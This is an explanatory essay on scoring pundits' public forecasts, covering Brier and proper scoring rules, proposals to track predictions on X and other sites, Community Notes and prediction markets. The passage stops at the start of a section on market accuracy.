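# Public tracking of forecasts: whether it can improve collective judgement, and what incentives would keep it honest

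## What it means to track and score public forecasts

Forecast tracking means recording what people say will happen, checking later whether it did, and publishing each person's results. Meteorologists have the longest experience with it. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, noted that they had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a weather forecast. The practice has since spread to politics, economics and technology, mostly through specialised websites where volunteers answer set questions with probabilities. Pundits, who comment on public affairs to an audience, have largely not taken part, though a number of writers and programmers have proposed ways to bring them in since the late 2000s.

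Public forecasts are hard to score partly because people word them loosely. In 2004 Bill Gates, then chairman of Microsoft, predicted, "Two years from now, spam will be solved." The Spokesman-Review's *On the Web* quoted the line among the worst misses on Wrong Tomorrow, a website Maciej Cegłowski ran to hold pundits to their predictions. The prediction is fairly good for such a remark because it has a date. But it has no probability, and "solved" could mean that filters catch nearly all junk mail or that people stop sending it. A scorer in 2006 might well have reached opposite verdicts under those two readings.

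A tracker is any public system that records forecasts, settles them and shows the results by person. It has to close gaps like these before it can score anything. Sempere (2023), in *Incorporate keeping track of accuracy into X (previously Twitter)*, reduces the work to three steps: predict, resolve and tally.

### Predict

A forecast is a statement about a future event, ideally with a probability and a date. Sempere illustrates the forms it can take with Tesla's market value in 2030. Someone could say the company will be worth a trillion dollars, give that a 70% chance, name a range, or draw a curve of possible values. Sempere recommends the single probability. A flat yes or no hides the doubt people normally have, while ranges and curves are awkward to score on the same scale as other forecasts.

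A usable version of the Gates remark might be "By the end of 2006, less than 1% of the mail that reaches inboxes at the five largest email services will be spam, with 80% probability." The wording is easier to supply than the probability, which has to come from Gates. If the tracker invents the number, it is scoring its own guess, and if it treats a missing number as certainty, it may penalize him for confidence he never had.

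A forecast can include a percentage without giving a probability. *2025 in AI predictions*, an online review of that year's claims, includes one from an X user: "75% on humanity's last exam by the end of the year." Humanity's Last Exam is a test of very hard questions for AI systems, and the reviewer graded the claim false because the best score had reached only 37.2%. The 75% is the score the user expected some system to reach, and readers cannot tell how confident the user was.

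### Resolve

Resolving a forecast means deciding whether the event happened, and resolution criteria are the rules, written in advance, for making that decision. Metaculus, one of the larger forecasting websites, explains in its *FAQ* that the criteria are written early so that everyone understands, before and after the event, which outcomes count. Sempere also allows forecasts to be resolved as "ambiguous", but wants this to be rare because people who put effort into a forecast feel they have wasted their time when nobody can settle it.

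Another entry on Wrong Tomorrow shows how disputes arise when scoring rules aren't set in advance. The technology blogger Robert Scoble had written: "Three things will join in 2005: cell phones. Hard drives. Skype." The site listed this as wrong. In April 2009, in the comments under Yudkowsky's post *Wrong Tomorrow* (2009), a reader objected that Skype had now come to the iPhone, so Scoble had missed only the date, and added that Scoble had called the whole list a bit tongue-in-cheek. One could reply that the iPhone uses flash memory, not a hard drive. Both of the reader's objections are reasonable, but neither can be settled unless someone wrote down beforehand what "join" meant and whether Scoble was serious.

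There are several proposals for who should decide whether a forecast came true. Sempere's candidates range from the person who wrote the question to a randomly drawn jury. In August 2026 Raemon, who works on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed settling vague predictions with a system like Community Notes, in which X users write and rate corrections to posts. Even when the criteria are clear, somebody has to look up the answer. World Monitor (2026), a website that publishes forecasts with a scorecard, admitted in October 2026 that an audit had found errors in the scorecard, including outcomes it had recorded without reading the data that decided them.

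### Tally

A track record is the set of settled forecasts made by one person or account, with their scores. The simplest way to read one is to check its calibration, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a person is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the forecasts they made at about 70% will have come true.

Brier published an early table comparing 85 rain forecasts with how often it rained. It rained half the time when forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, 40% of the time when they gave 60% to 79%, and 7% of the time when they gave less than 20%. So they could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their forecasts of 60% or more were much too high. Anyone with the table could correct for that, which is one of the main uses of a track record.

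A forecaster can be well calibrated without skill. Where it rains on three days in ten, anybody who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning will be perfectly calibrated. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) describe the aim as making forecasts as sharp as possible, meaning concentrated on particular outcomes, while keeping them calibrated.

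The Brier score is a single number that reflects both calibration and the ability to sort likely events from unlikely ones. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete certainty about something that turns out false scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Brier's own version added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are twice as large. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. On the scale used here, the forecasters averaged 0.095, while someone repeating "30%" would have averaged 0.21. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, shows that the average score equals the unpredictability of the events, minus a credit for sorting likely events from unlikely ones, plus a penalty for poor calibration.

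What makes the Brier score suitable for public use is the way it treats exaggeration. Suppose someone believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, they expect a score of 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages out at 0.21. If they claim certainty, they expect 0 seven times in ten and 1 three times in ten, an average of 0.30. Since lower is better, honesty pays. The same holds for any belief p and any stated probability q, because the expected score works out as

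p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term. The second is the penalty for misstating a belief, and it is zero only when q equals p. This penalty is small for slight exaggerations (0.01 for saying 80% while believing 70%) but grows quickly as they get larger.

A scoring rule is called proper if no forecaster can expect to do better by stating a probability other than the one they believe. Gneiting and Raftery call it strictly proper if the honest answer is also the only best one, as it is for the Brier score. Many sensible-looking rules are not proper. If a tracker used the plain gap between forecast and outcome instead of the squared gap used in the Brier score, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The best-known proper alternative is the log score, based on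 the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It punishes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does, and the penalty is infinite for a forecast of 0% on something that then happens.

Even a proper score can encourage people to misstate their forecasts, depending on how it is used. MacKay points out that a weather forecaster's bonus has to be proportional to the score, because a bonus that starts at some threshold brings back the incentive to misstate. If a badge went to everyone who scored below 0.05 on a question, someone who honestly said 70% could do no better than 0.09 and would never get it. By saying 80% instead, the same person would get it whenever the event happened.

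Prizes for first place also give forecasters a reason to misstate their probabilities, and so does any leaderboard. MacKay's mathematics department at York runs prediction tournaments for football championships, and he expects players in second or third place near the end to overstate their confidence, since they can win only if an unlikely prediction comes true. When he was leading the 2010 tournament with a few games left, he submitted more cautious probabilities than he had calculated, to protect his lead.

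Scores are also hard to compare between people who forecast different events. Where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster can average a Brier score of 0.09 by saying "10%" every day, but where it rains every other day, saying "50%" every day yields a worse score of 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of events. Pundits who choose their own subjects will almost never meet that condition.

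### Three jobs for attention

Nearly all proposals for tracking pundits also involve attention, meaning how many people see a forecast or care about its subject. A tracker can use attention in three ways, and a phrase like "rank forecasts by attention" doesn't specify which.

A tracker must select which forecasts to record, because it can't take in everything that people post. Popularity is an obvious criterion. Althaus and Kokotajlo (2020), in *Incentivizing forecasting via social media*, imagined a version of Twitter that would offer users forecasting questions on trending topics. Yudkowsky wanted visitors to Wrong Tomorrow to vote for the most interesting predictions, so that the site could put one on its front page each day. Selection determines which forecasts go into the average, and this can matter more than the score of any single forecast. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post observed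 that a pundit with a dozen entries, all correctly marked wrong, might have had only the wackiest 1% of their predictions submitted.

A tracker can also weight settled forecasts by how much attention they received. Suppose a pundit has ten settled forecasts. A thousand people saw each of nine forecasts with a Brier score of 0.10, and a million people saw the other, which scored 0.80. The plain average is 0.17, which is very good, but the average weighted by views is 0.79, which is very bad. The plain average measures how good the pundit is at forecasting, while the weighted one comes closer to measuring the accuracy of what the audience saw. Althaus and Kokotajlo suggest weighting forecasts by social importance, with little or no reward for accuracy about sport. Whatever the weights are, the tracker has to fix them before the outcome is known. If a forecast counts for more because the event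 came true and made headlines, the weighted score is no longer proper, and people gain by overstating the chance of dramatic events.

The third job is to reward forecasters with reach, meaning how many people a platform shows an account's posts to. Sempere would display the tally near an account's name and have X's algorithm show accurate accounts "a bit more at the margin". Althaus and Kokotajlo would give extra visibility to users who forecast better than the community does, as one ranking factor among many. Being better than the community is a threshold of the sort MacKay warns about. The incentive would stay honest if reach rose with each improvement in the score, but not if it jumped at that threshold.

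A tracker can use attention for one of these jobs and not the others. According to its maker's description on Product Hunt, Calibrated, a 2026 tracker of economists, investors and other public figures, matches each claim to a live contract on Polymarket or Kalshi and calculates Brier scores automatically when the contract settles. Both are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Calibrated therefore records only claims on subjects that enough people wanted to bet on, which means attention indirectly determines which claims it selects. As a separate website, it has no reach to give forecasters.

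### What "collective sanity" could mean

Some hope that these schemes would make whole societies think better. Althaus and Kokotajlo write that, in the best case, the world's "sanity waterline might go up by a noticeable amount". The term comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Raising the Sanity Waterline* (2009), which treats religion as a symptom of generally poor reasoning that would be covered as the waterline, the general standard of reasoning, rose. He asks what one could teach students, without mentioning religion, so that a survey five years later would find that more of them had given it up than in a control group. The thought experiment is useful even to readers who reject his view of religion, because it has a specific outcome and a comparison group, which talk of collective sanity usually lacks.

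Researchers could test whether public tracking makes people's beliefs more accurate by putting dated questions to a random sample, scoring the answers, and comparing people who have seen track records with those who have not. A platform could check whether tracking changes who gets heard by comparing accounts' scores with their reach and watching whether views move towards the accurate accounts. The quality of decisions is much harder to measure, since nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. *Bottlenecks to more impactful crowd forecasting*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts can improve decisions only if the questions bear on a real choice, the forecasts are good enough to trust, and decision-makers are willing to use them. Its author knew of few cases in which crowd forecasts had affected an important decision.

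Success on one measure may not carry over to the next. For example, accurate commentators might gain followers who already agreed with them, which would increase their reach without changing what people believe.

Opinion is split roughly three ways on whether public tracking would change any of these measures. Sempere, like Althaus and Kokotajlo, wants platforms to score people where they already post, so that audiences and algorithms can favour those who have been right. Others would trust market prices over personal records because, as *Prediction market* on gwern.net argues, a market punishes ignorance as much as it rewards knowledge and so draws out what people really believe. Sceptics expect little from either approach because they doubt that most people want to make forecasts, look up anyone's record or act on what they find.

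## The case for scoring forecasts on social platforms

Supporters of scoring people on social platforms usually start with a complaint about pundits. In *Mantic Monday*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls commentators who were certain that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction, and whose audiences still treated them as authorities after they were proved wrong. Alexander would judge pundits by their win-loss record rather than write them off for one mistake, since anyone who makes clear predictions will get some of them wrong. Researchers, notably the psychologist Philip Tetlock, worked out how to measure that record by asking people for probabilities, but pundits never adopted the method.

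The people who did take up forecasting mostly use specialised websites, and Althaus and Kokotajlo doubt that the general public will join them. They offer several guesses about why. Few people enjoy forecasting for its own sake. On real-money markets the average trader loses, because one trader's gain is another's loss and the site charges fees. A reputation as a good forecaster earns little respect outside a small circle. Staff have to write and settle each question, so a site can offer only a few on any one subject. Newcomers also find the pages complicated. These obstacles make one another worse. They point out that even if a million people would use Metaculus regularly after trying it once, very few of them will ever hear of it.

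Social platforms already have the audience, and they control views, which people badly want. Althaus and Kokotajlo mention hundreds of videos on how to game YouTube's recommendations, many of them with more than a million views. They argue that someone willing to study thumbnails could spend a few hours learning to forecast if accurate forecasts brought in viewers. Supporters expect that accurate people would then gain followers, others who want followers would become more careful, and the public would hear more from people who tend to be right.

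Althaus and Kokotajlo prefer scoring forecasts to rewarding other virtues, such as nuance or charity towards opponents. They argue that Republicans and Democrats can both check whether a dated event happened, but would disagree about which posts were nuanced. Nearly everyone also claims to value being right.

In Althaus and Kokotajlo's best case, a few percent of users would make at least one forecast a month within a few years, and recommendation algorithms would reward truth about 10% more than they do now. They compare this to persuading most journalists to care 10% more about the truth. Neither number comes from data, but they show why supporters would rather slightly improve a platform with hundreds of millions of users than greatly improve a small website. Althaus and Kokotajlo also hope that forecasting would make users more reflective and less polarised, and cite Mellers, Tetlock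 and Arkes, who in 2018 found comparable effects among people in forecasting tournaments. But those people had chosen to forecast, so the finding may not carry over to users who answer a pop-up.

### Questions beside posts

Althaus and Kokotajlo illustrate their proposal with a Twitter user who posts that COVID-19 is battering Europe and that the mainstream media don't like to report it. A box opens under the post with popular questions on the subject, such as whether Europe or the United States will have had more COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and shows what the community currently expects. The user answers by moving a slider between "extremely unlikely" and "extremely likely", with the exact probability underneath. Twitter keeps the answer secret until the question resolves, so that nobody can copy it, and then shows it on the user's profile. Users with good records appear more often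 in places like the "Who to follow" list, and the best are also listed on a leaderboard.

The reward would change as the feature grew. At first Twitter would give credit for agreeing with the community whenever the community was right, to get people started. Later it would reward only those who did better than the community. One simple way to do that is to subtract the user's Brier score from the community's. Suppose the community says 60%, and a user says 80%. If the event happens, the user gains 0.12 (0.16 minus 0.04). If it doesn't, the user loses 0.28 (0.36 minus 0.64). When 80% really is the right probability, the average gain is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28, which is 0.04. More generally, if the right probability is p and the community says c, a user who says p can expect to gain

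(p − c)²

Someone who copies the community gains nothing, and someone who disagrees with it for no good reason will lose on average.

Giving good forecasters extra reach could promote accounts that aren't meant to inform. Althaus and Kokotajlo see little point in promoting Nihilist Arby's, a parody account that posts bleak jokes about fast food, even if its owner forecasts superbly. They would promote only accounts that mainly post information or, if Twitter can't tell those apart, only news outlets and their journalists. One reader of their proposal worried that forecasting skill is probably only loosely related to good writing, so a platform would have to decide how much of one to trade for the other. Althaus and Kokotajlo agreed that accuracy isn't the most important quality in a post, but they chose it because people can measure it and almost everyone can support it.

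They estimate that employing about 100 people to resolve questions and do related work would cost around $10 million a year. Metaculus had a little over 1,000 questions, and they think this budget might support only ten times as many, which they concede may be too few to interest people. They would therefore let communities of users propose and resolve questions, with employees as referees.

The secrecy rule dates from 2020, when the best forecasts to copy came from other people. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised ones. So a user can get a strong forecast from an AI without seeing anybody else's. Althaus and Kokotajlo might not mind, because they thought it would be good if most people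 deferred to the best forecasters. But the user's record would then reveal little about the user's own judgement, which an audience needs to know about when the same person comments on something nobody has turned into a question.

### A tally beside the name

In *Incorporate keeping track of accuracy into X (previously Twitter)*, Sempere proposes that users write forecasts on subjects they choose, each with a probability and a date. X would publish each person's calibration, and could add a Brier score and perhaps compare people who forecast on the same questions. Sempere also considers letting users bet against one another, with profits as the score, but judges this too complicated for a first version.

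The tally would sit near the account's name, where readers decide whom to trust. Sempere is thinking particularly of emergencies, such as wars and catastrophes, when people should listen "not to who is loudest but to who is most right". Sempere also calls tracking an asymmetric weapon, meaning it helps people who are trying to find the truth much more than people who aren't. A liar can buy followers, but would have to forecast well to get a good tally.

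Sempere wants X to launch something quickly, and points out that a minimal version takes fewer than 60 lines of code. The details would shape what people forecast. If anyone can write a question and settle it, X would get many questions, but some would be duplicates and some creators would settle theirs in their own favour. Sempere likens this to Manifold, a website where people bet play money on one another's questions. If volunteers tighten each question first and a jury settles it later, X would get fewer but more reliable questions, as on Metaculus.

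The main difficulty has been attracting users, not writing the software. In a 2021 grant application, Sempere described a working Twitter bot for recording predictions but doubted that the project was worth the time, because it would be valuable only if many people used it and Sempere had little ability to make anything go viral. Two years later Sempere addressed the proposal to X itself, which can put a feature in front of all its users at once.

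Works in Progress' *Markets in fact-checking* (2023) proposes a much harsher scheme than Sempere's small boost. Users would bet on whether posts were true and earn rating points for being right, and the platform would promote accounts with good records and limit the reach of those with bad ones. The article presents this as fairer than ordinary moderation because the platform could show that an account's reach depended on the user's own predictions. But a platform that cuts someone's reach has to defend every verdict behind the cut, and the article expects that many American conservatives would remain unconvinced. Its most useful suggestion for a voluntary scheme is that readers would learn to be wary of people who never bet, so staying out would also hurt a user's credibility.

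### People who never signed up

Until that happens, a pundit with a poor record can decline to join a voluntary scheme. A March 2026 LessWrong post proposed a website that would track influential people's predictions about AI with or without their consent. It would include well-known experts, staff at leading AI companies, and superforecasters, the people with the best results in forecasting tournaments. It would also cover widely read scenarios such as *AI 2027*, which describes a rapid path to superhuman AI. The site would import forecasts from Metaculus, Manifold and similar sites, and software would search interviews, posts and podcasts for others. Anyone could submit a prediction, which moderators would check and add to the page of whoever made it.

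The author's main complaint is that experts have an incentive to be vague, since hedging protects them from being proved wrong in a way that committing to a date doesn't. The site would therefore record vague predictions too. Its editors would clarify the meaning where possible. Otherwise, they would give an overall impression of whether the person was right and flag their uncertainty. This would make the records more complete, but these impressions couldn't be used to calculate Brier scores.

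HN Predictions' *The Ledger* (2026) shows how many forecasts can be graded without anybody's cooperation. HN Predictions collected 670 threads of predictions, going back to 2008, from Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers and technology companies. It extracted 14,035 forecasts that seemed possible to grade. By the end of November 2026 it had graded 5,807 of them against public sources, and 41% had come true cleanly. It also publishes a leaderboard. The 41% is hard to interpret because most people who predict in a forum thread don't give probabilities. It would be a poor result if the users thought the events were likely, but an impressive one if they were long shots.

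Software could do the same for politicians, executives and commentators. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025), a set of ideas for AI tools from a research organisation, includes a browser widget that would rate public figures on their past statements. AI would gather these, sort them into factual claims, predictions and promises, and check each kind separately. It could then warn readers when someone is reliable on one subject but tends to overpromise on another. For vague claims, Forethought suggests averaging over the plausible readings. If a scorer thought there was a 40% chance that Bill Gates meant "spam filters will work" and a 60% chance that he meant "people will stop sending spam", the prediction would count as 40% true if only the filters had worked.

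Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, depending on how thorough the check is, and many readers could share the result. It is more worried about whether people would care enough to use such a tool, whether they would trust it, and how its makers would avoid lawsuits. Unreliable people would have a strong incentive to attack the ratings, and might build rival tools that rate them more favourably.

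The March post's author tried to build the tracker with an AI coding tool and found it too much for one sitting. The author has two other worries, both about how readers would use the records. If everyone adjusts their views to match whoever has the best record, experts may copy one another, and their agreement will look like independent evidence when it isn't. The author would therefore record only views that people had formed for themselves, though it would be hard to tell from an interview whether someone had. A person could also build a good record and then use it to push one bad forecast at a crucial moment. The author thinks this risk is manageable as long as readers don't rely on a few top names.

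### Posts that become forecasts

Raemon's August 2026 proposal is meant to include reluctant pundits without leaving the platform. Raemon began by asking what could make a whole society, or at least its intellectuals, substantially saner. Raemon thinks accurate forecasting has stayed out of the mainstream mainly because it needs precise resolution criteria, which ordinary users won't write, and so looked for a design that doesn't need them.

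When a user posts something that reads like a prediction, X would automatically let other users follow it. Later, a language model would make a first ruling on whether the prediction came true and pick out evidence, and users would vote on controversial cases, as in Community Notes. Readers would see a percentage that reflects how far people think the prediction came true and how much they disagree about it. A list of evidence would appear below the percentage, and users could rate each item for relevance. People who made good predictions would get a badge and a place on a leaderboard, and Raemon wants both to be fun.

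The percentage would come from the voters, so X would still have to ask the author how likely they thought the event was. It could then compare the two numbers. If the author said 90% and voters later judged the prediction 70% true, the squared gap would be 0.04. The author would do best by stating the percentage they expected voters to settle on, so on a divisive subject they would partly be forecasting public opinion.

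One LessWrong reader objected to Raemon's ideas on the grounds that pundits have a strong incentive to stay vague, because any such system could embarrass those who know their predictions are worthless. Raemon agreed that this was difficult to solve completely, but argued that a prompt that appears by default would still lead some people to be clearer, and that as more of them were, vague pundits would begin to look strange. This is the same hope as in Works in Progress, and it depends on enough respected people accepting the prompt early.

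The other objection was about the work involved. A commenter estimated that a change affecting most X users would take 100 or 1,000 times as much work as some similar ideas, and asked why Raemon didn't try it first on LessWrong, which Raemon helps to run. Raemon agreed to start with prototypes there or on Manifold, followed by an optional trial on X, and accepted that failure on LessWrong would be evidence against the plan. Success there would be weaker evidence for it, because the site has no large opposing camps. For the same reason, LessWrong's staff had found that voting algorithms like that of Community Notes gave nearly the same results as ordinary votes. A trial there could show whether writers put up with the prompts, but not whether political opponents would accept the rulings. By the end of the discussion Raemon was more interested in a private writing tool that would point out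 the predictions in a draft and help the author make them precise.

### Credit for forecasts that people care about

Raemon wants a record of who "predicted accurate things that anyone cared about". Without the condition that people care, a forecaster could collect points on trivia. Sempere similarly argues that if a site rewards accuracy on each question, people will choose easy questions over useful ones. Predictable events bring better Brier scores, so a leaderboard of average scores favours people who forecast the obvious.

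HN Predictions has examples of how this might look. In November 2026 its makers credited a user with predicting that the AI company Anthropic would go public that month in one of the largest share offerings in history. The user wrote this on 12 November, a week before the shares began trading. The prediction was correct, but it deserves much less credit than the same prediction made a year earlier.

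Comparing people with the community, as Althaus and Kokotajlo suggest, removes the reward for stating the obvious, since a user who says 99% when everyone else does gains nothing. But it also encourages users to look for questions that few others have thought about. Suppose three people have guessed 50% on an obscure local planning decision, and a user who reads the council minutes can tell that the right figure is 95%. That user can expect to gain 0.2025 (0.45 squared). On a presidential election, where thousands of people have already forecast 60%, an excellent analyst who knows that the right figure is 65% can expect to gain only 0.0025, which is 81 times less. Raemon similarly complains that prediction markets encourage people to hunt for badly priced contracts rather than make useful predictions.

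Weighting points by attention can reverse this. If 100 people care about the planning decision and 100,000 care about the election, and points rise in proportion to those numbers, the election forecast earns about 12 times as many points as the planning forecast. A forecaster who knows a little about an important question then has a reason to use that knowledge.

How well this works depends on how the platform measures attention. If it counts views of the post, an election forecast from a celebrity will get far more weight than the same forecast from an unknown analyst, who will struggle to rise however accurate they are. That would defeat one of the scheme's main purposes, which is to find good forecasters whom few people follow. If the platform instead counts interest in the question, everyone who answers it gets the same weight.

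Interest in a question also differs from its importance. One reader of Althaus and Kokotajlo's proposal objected to the low weight it gives sport, arguing that people who forecast sport well probably forecast other things well too, and that some people may find sport more comfortable to start with than politics. Forethought worries instead that scoring people for reliability would teach them to be boring, since safe, dull statements are the easiest to get right. It suggests leaderboards that combine trustworthiness with novelty or interestingness. An obscure but startling prediction would do well under that rule, whereas it would do badly if only existing interest counted. A platform that wanted early warnings of things nobody is discussing yet would need something like Forethought's rule.

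### How the four proposals compare

| Proposal | Who is tracked | Who resolves | What is rewarded | What the authors doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Althaus and Kokotajlo, 2020 | Users who answer suggested questions | Platform staff, perhaps with randomly chosen members of the public | Doing better than the community, with extra reach and a leaderboard | Whether a platform would adopt it, whether users would trust the rulings, whether it would become politicised |
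| Sempere, 2023 | X users who choose to make forecasts | Left open, from the question's creator to a jury | Accuracy, with a visible tally and a small boost | Whether people would pick easy questions or chase the score |
| LessWrong post, March 2026 | Influential voices on AI, with or without their agreement | The site's editors, by impression where the wording is vague | Being right, with a better public reputation | Whether readers would defer too much, whether someone would exploit a good record |
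| Raemon, 2026 | Anyone whose post reads like a prediction | A language model, then users' votes | Accurate forecasts that people cared about, with a badge and a leaderboard | Whether the rulings would work, whether it could be fun, whether pundits would resist |

The tracker proposed in March 2026 is the only one of the four designs that needs no platform's permission, but it can affect a pundit's audience only if people look the pundit up or journalists quote the results. The other designs put the record where everybody will see it, which requires a company's agreement. Althaus and Kokotajlo admit that large technology companies rarely adopt a feature because outsiders want it, and say that they had become less convinced of their idea's importance and feasibility. They found Facebook's Forecast app encouraging, and suggested starting with smaller companies such as Substack or with a browser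 extension. Raemon's hope for X rests on Elon Musk, its owner, who has long praised Community Notes and, in Raemon's view, still trusts the team that runs it.

### Forecasts inside Community Notes

Community Notes might be an easier place to start, because X's users already write notes under other people's posts. Young (2023), in *Should Twitter have prediction markets in Community Notes?*, saw a small chance of persuading the Community Notes team to make it much easier to cite prediction markets, and asked other forecasting enthusiasts whether that was a good idea. One argument for it is that markets reward accuracy, but Young thought it unwise to change a huge information system because one person had a good idea.

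*Predictions on X to improve information*, an options paper that Young circulated with the question, sets out several versions. In the simplest, a note would show a card with the current price from an outside market. That would be easy to build, but the contract might not match what people are arguing about. The paper's example is a market on who was responsible for the explosion at a hospital in Gaza. If American sources decide the outcome, the price will mean little to people who don't trust them. The suggested remedy is to let note writers choose the market, so that markets with rules acceptable to both sides would gradually prevail.

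In a more ambitious version, note writers would ask questions, forecast the answers and put the combined forecast in a note. This version is closest to the four proposals because, over the years, it would also produce track records for note writers and some large accounts. The paper acknowledges that people might have little incentive to take part, and suggests testing the idea on questions that X can settle automatically, such as whether a post will soon receive a note, though the answers would be much less useful. Markets open to everyone on X would give the strongest incentives but would significantly change what it is like to use the platform.

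One reply to Young was that this needed no new feature, since anybody can already link to a market from a note. Few people seem to have done so. Traders on Manifold bet on whether a link to one of its markets would appear in a note during 2023, and the answer was no. Manifold's *Link to a market in a Twitter Community Note* offered users 1,000 units of play money for getting a link into a note, and someone eventually did.

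Notes are also an awkward place for forecasts because X shows a note only when raters with different perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. Raters can check a note about the past against its sources, but they can't check a 70% chance that one party will win an election that way, and supporters of the other party may well vote it down. The forecasts X showed would tend to be those both sides already found plausible.

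DiResta (2026) reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that six AI systems run by X now dominate the writing of notes, although human raters still decide which notes appear. If X added forecasts today, its AI systems would probably write most of them. Readers might then see good probabilities under a pundit's post without learning about the pundit's record.

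## The case for market prices instead of personal records

Some people would be content with a good probability under a pundit's post, even if they learned nothing about the pundit. The economist Robin Hanson came to this view before the World Wide Web existed, while working with people trying to build something like it. In the Cato Institute's 2026 podcast *Prediction Markets, with Robin Hanson*, he recalls that they hoped making criticism easier to find would leave everyone "a little less stupid" about public questions. He began to doubt that criticism would help much, and wondered whether betting would do better.

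In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) argued that universities reward academics for telling a good story, whether or not it turns out to be right. His remedy was to let anyone bet on scientific questions and to print the odds in newspapers, like share prices. One of his examples is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast, decades before geologists accepted it. In a betting market, Wegener could have offered odds that implied a 20% chance of being right. Geologists who called the theory impossible would have had to bet against him or leave 20% as the published estimate.

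A price also spares readers from having to decide whom to trust. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and has invested in Polymarket, complains of a "lack of knowledge (and worse, lack of consensus) about whom to trust", in a passage that Blockworks' *Crypto's emerging use case* reprinted. And a price applies to one question, whereas a reputation carries over to others. Hanson's 1990 paper gives the example of Piers Corbyn, an astrophysicist who was winning 80% of his weather bets with a bookmaker while the official forecasters ignored him. Corbyn later became well known for denying that people are warming the climate. Readers who had learned to trust him because of his weather bets might have been misled about the climate, a risk they would have avoided by following only the odds on next month's weather.

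Advocates also like that people can lose money on careless predictions in a market. In December 2025, according to DL News' *Prediction markets no riskier than stock markets*, Buterin wrote that he had sometimes read a frightening headline, checked Polymarket and felt calmer. One of his examples was Elon Musk's 2024 post that civil war in Britain was inevitable, at a time when Polymarket traders put the chance at 3%. The comparison is a little unfair to Musk, because he gave no date and a contract must have one. But readers could compare the post with the price on the day it appeared, whereas a track record would have helped them only if Musk had already made many similar forecasts.

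### From price to probability

Suppose a contract pays $10 if US inflation is below 3% in December, and nothing otherwise. As Hanson explains on the podcast, an exchange can create such contracts by splitting $10 into two contracts, one that pays if inflation is below 3% and one that pays if it isn't. Together they are always worth $10, so if the first sells for $3.30, the second should sell for about $6.70. Someone who buys the first for $3.30 breaks even on average if the event has a 33% chance, which is why people read the price as a probability.

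Suppose a trader has studied rents and thinks the chance is 50%. Each contract is worth $5 to the trader on average, so buying one at $3.30 brings an expected profit of $1.70. The trader's purchases use up the cheapest offers and raise the price to about $5, where the expected profit is zero. Anyone who thinks 50% is too high can then expect to profit by betting the other way. The trader can also sell before December, for example if good news in October lifts the price to $6.

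In a simple model, every 100 contracts bought might raise the price by one percentage point. Moving it from 33% to 50% then takes 1,700 contracts, at an average price of $4.15 and an expected profit of 85 cents each, or $1,445 altogether. More generally, if the market's probability is c and the right one is p, a trader who knows p can expect to make

½V(p − c)²

Here V, which measures the market's depth, is the total payout on the contracts needed to push the price from 0 to 100%, or $100,000 in this example. The rest of the formula matches the reward for beating the community in Althaus and Kokotajlo's scheme, and it rewards honesty for the same reason. A trader who pushes the price beyond p expects to lose money on the last contracts.

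Some traders have other motives. Ryan Bourne, who hosts the podcast, asked Hanson about a billionaire who bets heavily that a bill will fail, hoping that lawmakers will see the price and abandon the bill. Hanson replied that such attempts make prices more accurate. He divides traders into wolves, who have information, and sheep, who trade for some other reason. Wolves profit by trading against sheep, including manipulators. When wolves expect more manipulation, more of them trade, and they look harder for information.

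Informed traders can correct a mispriced market only if enough of them notice the error. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of bets on whether people will achieve their own goals, found that trades placed at random on Manifold moved prices for weeks, with the largest effects in markets with few traders. Buterin (2024), in *From Prediction Markets to Information Finance*, adds that if everyone trusted market prices completely, any rich person could manipulate them, because nobody would dare to bet the other way.

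### Prices in feeds and newsrooms

Market prices have already reached the audiences that supporters of personal records want to reach. X made Polymarket its official prediction market partner in June 2025. That November, Google said it would show prices from Kalshi and Polymarket in Google Finance, and in December CNN and CNBC both announced partnerships with Kalshi. The publisher of The Wall Street Journal also has a deal with Polymarket. Trading apps have spread the contracts too. Roberts (2026) reported in Fortune that volume on Robinhood rose from 9 billion contracts in the first quarter of 2026 to 13 billion in the second.

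Buterin sees Polymarket as a betting site for those who bet and a news site for everybody else. After Venezuela's election in July 2024, he assumed that the protests against Nicolás Maduro would fail, as earlier ones had. Then he saw that traders gave Maduro a 23% chance of losing power, with more than $100,000 at stake, and started to follow the story. Maduro stayed in power, but Buterin still thinks the price was useful because he learned from it that the attempt to oust Maduro was serious. He recommends reading prices alongside the news, because an unexpected price move may mean there is a story worth reading, and a dramatic story that doesn't move the price may be exaggerated.

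People disagree about whether market prices have made journalists more careful. In the comments under *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, an April 2026 post, one reader recalled that prominent outlets gave Hillary Clinton a 99% chance in 2016, and credited prediction markets with ending such overconfidence. Another found that two market-based sources had Clinton at 83% and 91% that October, while the statistician Nate Silver, working from polls, had her at 68% the night before the vote. A third replied that the market at 83% let each person stake only $850, so nobody could make serious money by correcting it. Pollsters also fixed their methods after 2016, before markets became prominent, and none of the commenters could separate the effect of better polling from that of markets.

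### How accurate the prices are

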